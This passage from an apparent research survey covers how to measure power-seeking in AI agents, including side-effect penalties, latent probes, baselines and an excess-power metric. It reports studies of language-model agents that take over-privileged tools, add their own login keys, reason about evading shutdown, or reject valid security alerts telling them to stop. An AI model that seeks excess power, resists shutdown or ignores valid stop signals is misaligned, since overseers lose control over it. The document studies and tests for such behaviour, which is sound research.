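Other recent methods combine value estimation with latent prediction. *TD-JEPA* (2025) learns separate encoders for states and tasks by predicting latent vectors several steps ahead under different policies. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists two further approaches, planning in a general world model and training on randomly generated rewards. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026), Tamassia, De Smet and Marra make the predicted reward depend only on a symbolic part of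 the latent state. Their model can adapt to new rewards on those symbols without more data. If one symbol recorded whether the agent held the key, an experimenter could include goals that depend directly on that symbol. All these methods are designed to perform new tasks, so their success rates don't measure how accurately they would rank states by POWER.

### One random goal in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended attainable utility preservation (AUP) from small gridworlds to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells and could destroy fragile green patterns along the way, but the task reward did not depend on the green cells.

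An agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder learned to compress its observations into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward, because learning a separate random reward for every possible observation would have taken far too much data. A network then trained for a million steps to learn how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. Finally, the main agent trained with a penalty for changing this attainable utility, compared with doing nothing.

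The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm (PPO) without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with random growth | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

When Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a random projection of the image, the agent still cut side effects by 48% in the task with random growth, but the projection helped little in the other tasks. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, and a longer latent vector usually led to more side effects. They found that rewards based on longer vectors were harder to learn, so the value estimates were presumably worse.

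As with the gridworlds, they suspect that so few goals were enough to detect damage because the values of different goals are correlated. The value of a single goal is still a poor estimate of POWER, because an agent may be well placed to achieve one arbitrary goal and badly placed to achieve any other.

### Reading resources from latent vectors

If the environment has an inventory, the experimenter can read the tally from it. When the agent only imagines an outcome, or when nobody has access to the inventory, the tally has to be estimated from the latent vector. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that predicts a known quantity from the latent vector while the world model stays fixed. Singh fitted a linear probe for position on 350 images and tested it on 150 others. It explained 99% of the variance, with an average error of 1.7 arena units.

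Position is an easy case because it affects the image at every step. A key in the agent's hand may change only a few pixels. If the agent puts the key in a bag, the image no longer shows it, and a probe can detect it only if the model combines information from earlier frames.

If a model has a decoder that turns latent vectors back into images, researchers can also count objects in those images, though a decoder trained to produce plausible pictures may draw a key that the latent vector doesn't clearly record. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead trains a classifier to recognize failures from latent vectors, then uses the world model's predictions to work out which states lead to failure. With a classifier trained to recognize when the agent has a key, the same approach could find the states from which the agent can get one.

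High accuracy alone doesn't validate a readout. If the agent holds the key in 5% of frames, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time, so the experimenter should report accuracy separately for frames with and without the key. A probe might also predict the key from the agent's position, if agents near the side rooms usually have it. To rule this out, the experimenter can test the probe on pairs of frames from held-out episodes, where the agent is on the same square in both frames but has the key in only one.

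The probe also has to work on vectors that the model predicts. With the original LeWorldModel, Singh's learned temporal distance had an average error of 10.4 frames when both vectors were encoded from real images, but 18.0 when one was the model's prediction. Training on both kinds of vector reduced these errors to 7.4 and 8.2. For a resource probe, the experimenter can run the same actions in the model and in the environment and compare the two inventories. This would also reveal coins that appear only in the model's predictions.

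Even a correct readout doesn't show that the model can predict what the resource does. We can test this by starting two imagined runs on the same square, one with the key and one without, and sending both agents to the locked door. If the model predicts the same result for both, the latent vector records the key but the predictor doesn't use it. The resource tally would then rise when the agent picks up the key, while reachability and attainable utility stayed the same. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap across four other training methods, where the rank correlation between planning success and how well a probe could read the physical state was only 0.32.

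### Errors from the model

Reachability and attainable utility depend on the best plan, and a search for the best plan tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose all of an agent's plans have the same true value, but the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best of 10 plans will look 0.077 better than it is, and the best of 1,000 will look 0.16 better. In the earlier comparison of rooms, a third reliable door raised POWER by only 0.083. A longer search, or a state with more plans to try, can therefore produce a higher score even if the agent has no more power.

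Some of these mistakes are shortcuts. Li and colleagues describe plans that end near the goal in latent space but follow a path that the agent can't take in the environment. A reachable-state count would include every state beyond such a shortcut.

Good average predictions don't rule this out. When Singh's planner used latent distance, the version of LeWorldModel with the largest one-step prediction error reached 80% of distant goals, while the version with the smallest error reached 26%. When Singh replaced latent distance with the learned temporal distance, the version with the smallest error reached 98%. Prediction error alone would not have revealed the fault in the latent distance measure.

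The latent space can also make the agent appear to have fewer or more options than it does. A model can make its predictions trivially accurate by giving every image the same vector. In this collapsed space, every measure that compares states would indicate that the agent has no choices. Training methods usually include a term to prevent collapse, but Wu and colleagues point out that the corrective signal from LeWorldModel's term vanishes as collapse approaches.

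The opposite problem is a latent space that encodes irrelevant detail, such as a flickering screen in the background, where each flicker can look like a new state. One check is to count the states that appear when the agent does nothing. If that count is almost as high as when the agent acts, most of the variety doesn't come from the agent's choices.

The number of dimensions in use does not reliably indicate either fault. One of Singh's models effectively used 19 of its 192 dimensions and another used 68, but latent distance was much less informative in the model that used more. Singh suggests that the additional dimensions recorded things unrelated to distance, but other differences between the models could also explain the result.

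Missing data usually cause the opposite error, a score that is too low. If agents pick up the key in one episode out of a thousand, there is a 90% chance that 100 recorded episodes contain no pickup. The model then has no examples of what the key does, and may predict that it does nothing. States that give an agent unusual power are often hard to reach, so this error can be largest where an accurate score matters most. A large distance between an imagined vector and the nearest training vector gives some warning. It is better to start some training episodes with the key already in the agent's hand.

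### Checking the results

An experimenter can train several world models from different random starting points, compute the power score in each, and report the spread. A state's score is unreliable if the models disagree about it, and may be wrong even if they agree, because models trained on the same data will all have missed the same key. Tests of the planner need repeating too. One of Wu and colleagues' models succeeded in 77% of attempts at a cube-moving task with the usual random seed, but averaged 70% with three new ones.

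Carrying out the plans in the real environment is a stronger test. If the model lists 200 reachable states, the experimenter can pick 50 at random and run the plan for each. If the agent reaches 40 of them, about 80% of the listed states are reachable by those plans, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. For attainable utility, the average real reward from a plan chosen in the model is an unbiased estimate of the plan's expected reward. The best policy must do at least as well, so this average also estimates a lower bound on attainable utility. The experimenter has to use new runs for this, not the ones used to choose the plan.

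You and colleagues tested which part of a planner was at fault by having a simulator carry out every candidate plan, which made all the predictions correct. Planning with their network of neighbors still worked better than planning with ordinary latent distance, which showed that the distance itself was causing failures. With the learned predictor, most distant goals in TwoRoom were within reach, and the team attributed the remaining failures there to prediction errors.

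Running plans can expose states that the model wrongly includes, but finding states that it has missed requires a world small enough to solve exactly. For example, a five-by-five grid with a key has at most 50 states if we record only the agent's square and whether it holds the key, so value iteration can compute POWER for each one. The experimenter then renders the states as images, trains the encoder and world model on those images alone, and compares the latent scores with the exact values.

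Computing the score in three versions helps locate errors. The first uses the true states and true dynamics, with the same sampled goals and search method as the latent measure. The second replaces the states with latent vectors, and the third also replaces the true dynamics with the learned predictor. A ranking error that first appears in the second version comes from the encoder or the distance measure, while one that appears only in the third comes from the predictor.

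The test world should include the difficulties the experimenter expects in the larger world, such as a one-way door, a flickering background and a room that rarely appears in the training data. It should also use a moderate discount factor γ. When γ is close to 1, picking up a key that the agent can put down again hardly changes POWER, so even a good latent measure could rank the states with and without the key wrongly because of sampling error.

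## How can an experiment tell seeking power from having it?

Standard POWER, potential empowerment and a count of reachable states all measure an agent's position rather than its behavior, so an agent that starts an episode at a junction holding a key scores high before it has done anything. To find out whether the agent seeks power, an experimenter has to measure what its actions changed, then determine how much of that change the task required.

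### Baselines

Let P(s) be any power score for a state. The simplest score for behavior is a difference, P(sₜ) − P(s′ₜ), where sₜ is the agent's state after t steps and s′ₜ is a baseline. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) values a key this way, as the gain in empowerment from having it. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines for their penalties, and all three can also serve for measurement:

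- **Starting state:** the state in which the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The experimenter adds up these differences over the run.

In the table, P is the number of places the agent could reach within five steps. An agent that has crashed or shut down can reach none.

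| What happens | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate opens on a timer while the agent waits | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent disables an off switch at the last moment and keeps its two places | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| A delivery robot steers around ten bends, always with two places in reach | 0 | +2 | +20 |
| The agent puts its key on a conveyor belt, which later carries the key away | −1 | −1 | 0 |

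If experimenters measure a change in power against the starting state, they will count the power gained when a gate opens as the agent's doing, even if the agent never touched the gate. They will also miss power-seeking when the agent disables its off switch, because the agent only kept the power it already had.

The inaction baseline corrects both errors but relies on doing nothing being harmless. For the delivery robot, doing nothing means a crash, so ordinary steering looks like a gain in power. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this problem affects any task that needs continuous control. One remedy is a default policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, but somebody has to design it for each task. The stepwise baseline counts steering as a gain at every bend, so the robot scores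 +20 though it can never reach more than two places.

The conveyor belt causes the opposite error. While the agent can still take the key back, its score hasn't changed. By the time the key is out of reach, doing nothing at the last step would have lost it too. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by running the world forward from both states with the agent doing nothing. If D(k) is the difference in P after k further steps, the action's score is

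(1 − γ) Σ γᵏ D(k).

If the key goes out of reach ten steps later, putting it on the belt scores −γ¹⁰, or −0.90 at γ = 0.99.

Lindner and colleagues discuss a case where this correction still fails when used as a penalty. An agent leaves the house by the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The penalty for opening the door includes the broken vase, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. A signed score avoids this problem because closing the door counts as a gain that nearly cancels the loss from opening it.

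It helps to separate the agent's contribution from what would have happened anyway. With the stepwise baseline, the total change over a run is

P(end) − P(start) = Σ [P(sₜ) − P(s′ₜ)] + Σ [P(s′ₜ) − P(sₜ₋₁)].

The first sum is the agent's contribution, and the second is drift, the change that would have occurred at each step without the agent. The gate's +1 is all drift. Over the ten bends, the agent contributes +20 and drift contributes −20, so the agent maintains its power rather than increasing it. The off switch shows the same pattern, with +2 from the agent and −2 from drift, so these sums can't distinguish an agent that resists shutdown from one that stays on the road.

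### The least power that earns the same reward

For instrumental behavior, the most useful comparison is with other ways of doing the same task. Let J(π) be the expected task reward of policy π and A(π) the average power along its runs. Then

excess(π) = A(π) − min A(π′), over all policies π′ with J(π′) ≥ J(π).

In the small world with a key and an exit, if the exit is locked, every successful policy has to take the key, so taking it adds no excess power. If the exit is open and the key lies on the shortest path, an agent earns the same reward with or without the key, so all the power from the key is excess. If fetching the key takes four extra steps, an agent that fetches it gives up 0.036 of reward. By lengthening the detour until the agent stops taking it, the experimenter can measure how much reward the agent will give up for power.

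In a small world, the experimenter can find the lowest-power policy exactly by linear programming, because reward and power are both weighted sums of the time spent in each state. In a larger world, the experimenter can train a second agent on the task reward minus a penalty for power. If the second agent ends up with more power than the true minimum, the measured excess will be too small.

The minimum is also a flawed baseline. The lowest-power policy may throw away its tools and lock every door behind it, and an agent that merely leaves its options unchanged seems to seek power by comparison. The experimenter should therefore also report the average power of a policy that acts as randomly as it can while earning the same reward.

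An agent with a low excess can still be unsafe. If the off switch would stop the agent before it finished, every policy that earns the full reward has to disable the switch, so disabling it adds nothing to the excess. Resistance to shutdown is most worrying in this case, so the experimenter should report the total gain in power next to the excess.

Which set of permissions counts as smallest can also depend on the score. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) looked for the smallest sets of software permissions that would suffice for each task, counting one set as smaller than another if it authorized only some of the same operations. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had two or more minimal sets that could not be ranked this way. For Google's services, the figure was 3.2%. For example, an agent can read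 the details of a BigQuery database project with either of two permissions. One authorizes 286 operations, of which 144 change something, and the other authorizes 565, of which 61 change something, so the smaller permission depends on whether the score counts all operations or only those that make changes. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' published tables, so the percentages don't show how often working agents face such choices.

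Xu then had six language models choose from lists that mixed minimal and larger sets. They picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but they picked the set with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the one chosen on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. An experimenter who checked only whether the choice was minimal would have missed this.

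In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) came close to an equal-reward comparison with language-model agents. Each of their 544 scenarios offered three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of them could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while low-privilege ones were still untried.

Simulated connection errors made this more common. In 5 scenarios GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool, in 13 it tried one low-privilege tool first, and in 35 it tried two first. After two tools have failed, an agent has some reason to doubt the third, so it may not have judged the remaining tools equally good.

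Some agents may not know which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios with each tool's privilege stated in its description. This reduced the choice of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the main effect was that agents tried the standard tools before switching to over-privileged ones. Not knowing the tools' privilege explains part of the behavior, but stating it may also hint at what the experimenter wants.

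### Whose model supplies the score

An incentive exists only relative to a model of the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the value of an action within a specified model and notes that an action that looks useful in an inaccurate model may fail in practice. An experimenter can compute the power score from any of three models, and the resulting scores measure different things.

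The true simulator gives the power the agent actually gained. An evaluator's learned model estimates the same thing when no simulator is available, but the evaluator has to check it against real runs. The agent's own world model gives the power the agent expected to gain, which is the relevant quantity for its motives. Comparing the simulator with the agent's model separates four cases:

| | Agent's model predicts a gain | Agent's model predicts no gain |
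|---|---|---|
| **Power really rises** | Possible power-seeking | Accident or side effect |
| **Power doesn't rise** | Possible failed attempt | No sign of power-seeking |

An agent can seek power and fail to get it, for example by picking up a key that opened doors in training but no longer does. An experimenter who measured power using only the true simulator would score that agent at zero. A language-model agent has no separate world model to inspect, so the experimenter can ask it beforehand what it expects a tool to do, though its answer may not match whatever guides its choice.

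An evaluator who can only watch an agent has fewer measures available. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) explains that estimating another agent's empowerment requires a simulator and a list of the actions that agent can take. The paper's alternative measure, the variety of states the other agent can reach, requires only observed transitions.

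### A protocol for a planning agent

Suppose the agent plans many steps ahead in the earlier hall, now without the tollgate. One room is open, and a key four steps away opens the other eight. The experimenter fixes the power score before training, keeps it out of the agent's reward, and varies four things.

An experiment can give the agent many different goals, through training or prompts. If each goal is to reach one of the nine rooms, a planner that pursues only its task should take the key for the eight locked rooms. Taking the key for 89% of goals is therefore instrumental convergence, with no sign of seeking power beyond what the tasks require. The informative test is whether the agent takes the key when its goal is the open room, for which the key is useless.

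**Horizon.** Now suppose the agent learns its goal only when it has to choose a room. With uniform rewards, settling in the open room is worth 0.5 on average, and fetching the key first is worth 0.9 × γ⁴, so fetching it is better only if γ is above 0.863. Fetching the key is worth 0.369 at γ = 0.8 and 0.733 at γ = 0.95. An agent that fetches it equally often at both settings isn't doing so for the key's option value. The power score's discount factor has to stay fixed while the agent's changes, because POWER also depends on γ.

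The experiment should vary how useful the power is and how many extra steps it takes to get. Some keys should open nothing, some should open rooms the agent has no use for, and some should require a detour. Taking a key that requires no extra steps is weak evidence of seeking power, because a planner that rates two paths equally will choose by whatever tie-breaking rule is in its code. The table shows how four kinds of agent should behave when taking the key or pulling the lever requires a few extra steps.

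| World | Knows its goal, the open room | Learns its goal late | Values power for itself | Picks up keys by habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key opens eight rooms | Leaves it | Takes it, if far-sighted | Takes it, if the detour is short enough | Takes it |
| Key opens nothing | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| A lever opens the eight rooms | Leaves it | Pulls it, if far-sighted | Pulls it, if the detour is short enough | Leaves it |

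An agent that knows its goal should often pass up POWER, since the route to more of it can be a detour.

An experimenter can test a measure of power-seeking on agents known to seek power and agents known not to. For a positive control, the experimenter can train agents on the task reward plus β times a power score, and check that measured power-seeking rises with β. The agents that Ji and colleagues trained with SEE to seek empowerment could also serve as positive controls. The test has to use a different power score from the one in the agents' reward, because agents can learn to exploit an estimator's errors. Negative controls include a planner that chooses the less powerful option when two are otherwise tied, and an agent that acts at random, which shows how often an agent gains power by chance.

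Failing to detect power-seeking is weak evidence of its absence without enough independent runs. If none of n runs shows the behavior, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 runs with no occurrences. Running one trained agent for many steps does not replace training several agents from different random starting points.

### Goals that fit the training

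Turner and colleagues' theorems concern goals in general, but training selects some goals over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what follows if an agent learns a goal that fits its training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal.

After training, the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or stay on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Its training places no limits on the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards always gives another goal consistent with that training. If shutdown is optimal for a goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes staying on optimal, because the agent collects the higher reward repeatedly. If there are n such states,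 each goal that favors shutdown corresponds to n that favor staying on. A theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states.

The swap works only if the agent is far-sighted enough for its discounted visits to the state to add up to more than one. If the state is ten steps away and the agent can stay there, the condition is γ⁹/(1 − γ) > 1, so the discount factor γ must exceed about 0.82.

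Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes the result as "analytic, not experimental". The result's weakest assumption is that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the set. Krakovna and Kramar's own example suggests that real training is more selective. In the game CoinRun, agents trained with a coin at the end of every level later ran past a coin placed elsewhere and went to the end. They had learned one of two natural goals rather than an arbitrary assignment of rewards to unfamiliar states. The proof also requires nonnegative rewards and allows shutdown to be rewarded only once, which favors staying on.

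The argument predicts that the share of agents that avoid shutdown rises with n as n/(n + 1). An experimenter could test this by training many agents and putting them in new worlds with different values of n.

### SysAdmin

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven language models as administrators of a simulated Linux server. Their baseline is the minimum resources and permissions each task needs, so the score is a judged measure of excess power, much like the surplus-based tallies. The score covers five dimensions: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. For example, an agent asked to configure remote access would be flagged if it also added its own login key to the administrator's account.

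Each model worked through ten tasks in a row under four conditions: a threat of termination, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither. Each model repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. A language-model judge flagged 51 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers confirmed 40. Counting only confirmed cases, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Gemini's behavior looked more like confusion than ambition, since it often started the next task in the queue without instructions. Before human review, the rate was 1.0% with the termination threat alone and 2.0% with neither prompt. Flags were more common on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns (8.7%) than on those that took five or fewer (1.0%).

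As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its scope and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can recognize blatant power-seeking, but not that it would catch subtler cases, such as an agent acting on its own that takes one unnecessary permission during ordinary work.

The correction also depends on how many cases the judge missed. Human reviewers found no errors in a sample of the unflagged tasks, and Azarm and colleagues assumed that all 2,749 were harmless. If 1% of those tasks were cases the judge had missed, the total would rise from 40 to about 67. The tasks are also not independent, because each conversation contains ten. Grok 4 Fast's result of zero comes from 40 conversations, which on their own can't rule out power-seeking in up to 7% of conversations.

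The definition of power-seeking matters more than these errors. In some runs, the experimenters sent the model a security alert with a valid code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the alerts and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, both on the grounds that the message might not be genuine. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals as resistance to goal modification rather than power-seeking, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. The low rates therefore describe unprompted attempts to gain access and resources on short tasks, by models that newer ones have since surpassed.

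### Judged labels and computed scores

A judge can recognize a deleted log or a misleading explanation, even though either would hardly change a count of reachable states, but judges disagree. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through successive stages of training. At each stage, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers to 76 prompts expressed instrumental reasoning, such as plans to evade shutdown. The rate of instrumental reasoning was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8%.

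A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of labels on average, 55.3% at the peak and 88.2% at the end. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with GPT-4o on 68.3%, 53.9% and 88.2%, so the fall in GPT-4o's flagging rate may be real, but these agreement figures do little to confirm it. The labels also concern what the model wrote, and no action gave it any power.

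Computed scores are repeatable and have units, but they depend on the world model, goals and baseline used. A compromise is to label actions in advance. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes how the game benchmark MACHIAVELLI does this for physical energy, money, well-being and social influence, then scores an agent over a sample of its runs.

An experimenter can also use computed scores to test a judge. The judge labels runs from a small world where the excess power of every run is known exactly, and the runs include some with large, small and zero excess. The results show how large the excess must be for the judge to detect it, which a positive control with explicit instructions can't show.

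### Several measures on the same agents

Few experiments have scored the same trained agents in more than one way. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compared adults, children and reinforcement-learning agents in the game Crafter. Thirteen agents trained with each of three rewards: one for visiting varied states, one for novelty and one for progress in the game. Another group acted at random.

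Lidayan and colleagues measured the entropy of the states each player visited, the share of the map covered, the achievements unlocked and the player's empowerment. They estimated empowerment over single steps from the player's own record of actions and results, and assumed that untried actions had random results. A player who could make a tool but had never tried to therefore got no credit for that ability.

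Adults had higher entropy and empowerment than any group of agents. Agents trained for novelty and agents trained for game progress had about the same empowerment, and both groups had more than the children. Agents trained to visit varied states scored lower than the other trained agents even on entropy. Over time, entropy rose quickly and leveled off, while empowerment kept rising. Among the human players, both measures correlated with achievements.

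This is weak evidence that the measures of power agree. Map coverage counts places a player visited, not places it could reach. The empowerment total sums over all the states in a player's record, so it partly reflects how much of the game the player has seen. The state description also includes the inventory, which ties empowerment to gathering things. An earlier study, *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), scored 26 pairings of agents and environments on realized empowerment and information gain, but information gain measures learning, not power. In the Crafter experiment by Ji and colleagues, empowerment estimates and achievement counts also rose together during training.

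No published experiment appears to have scored the same trained agents both by POWER or attainable utility and by empowerment, a reachable-state count or a resource tally. An experimenter could compute all four kinds of measure from the same logged runs if the agents were trained in a grid small enough to calculate POWER exactly.
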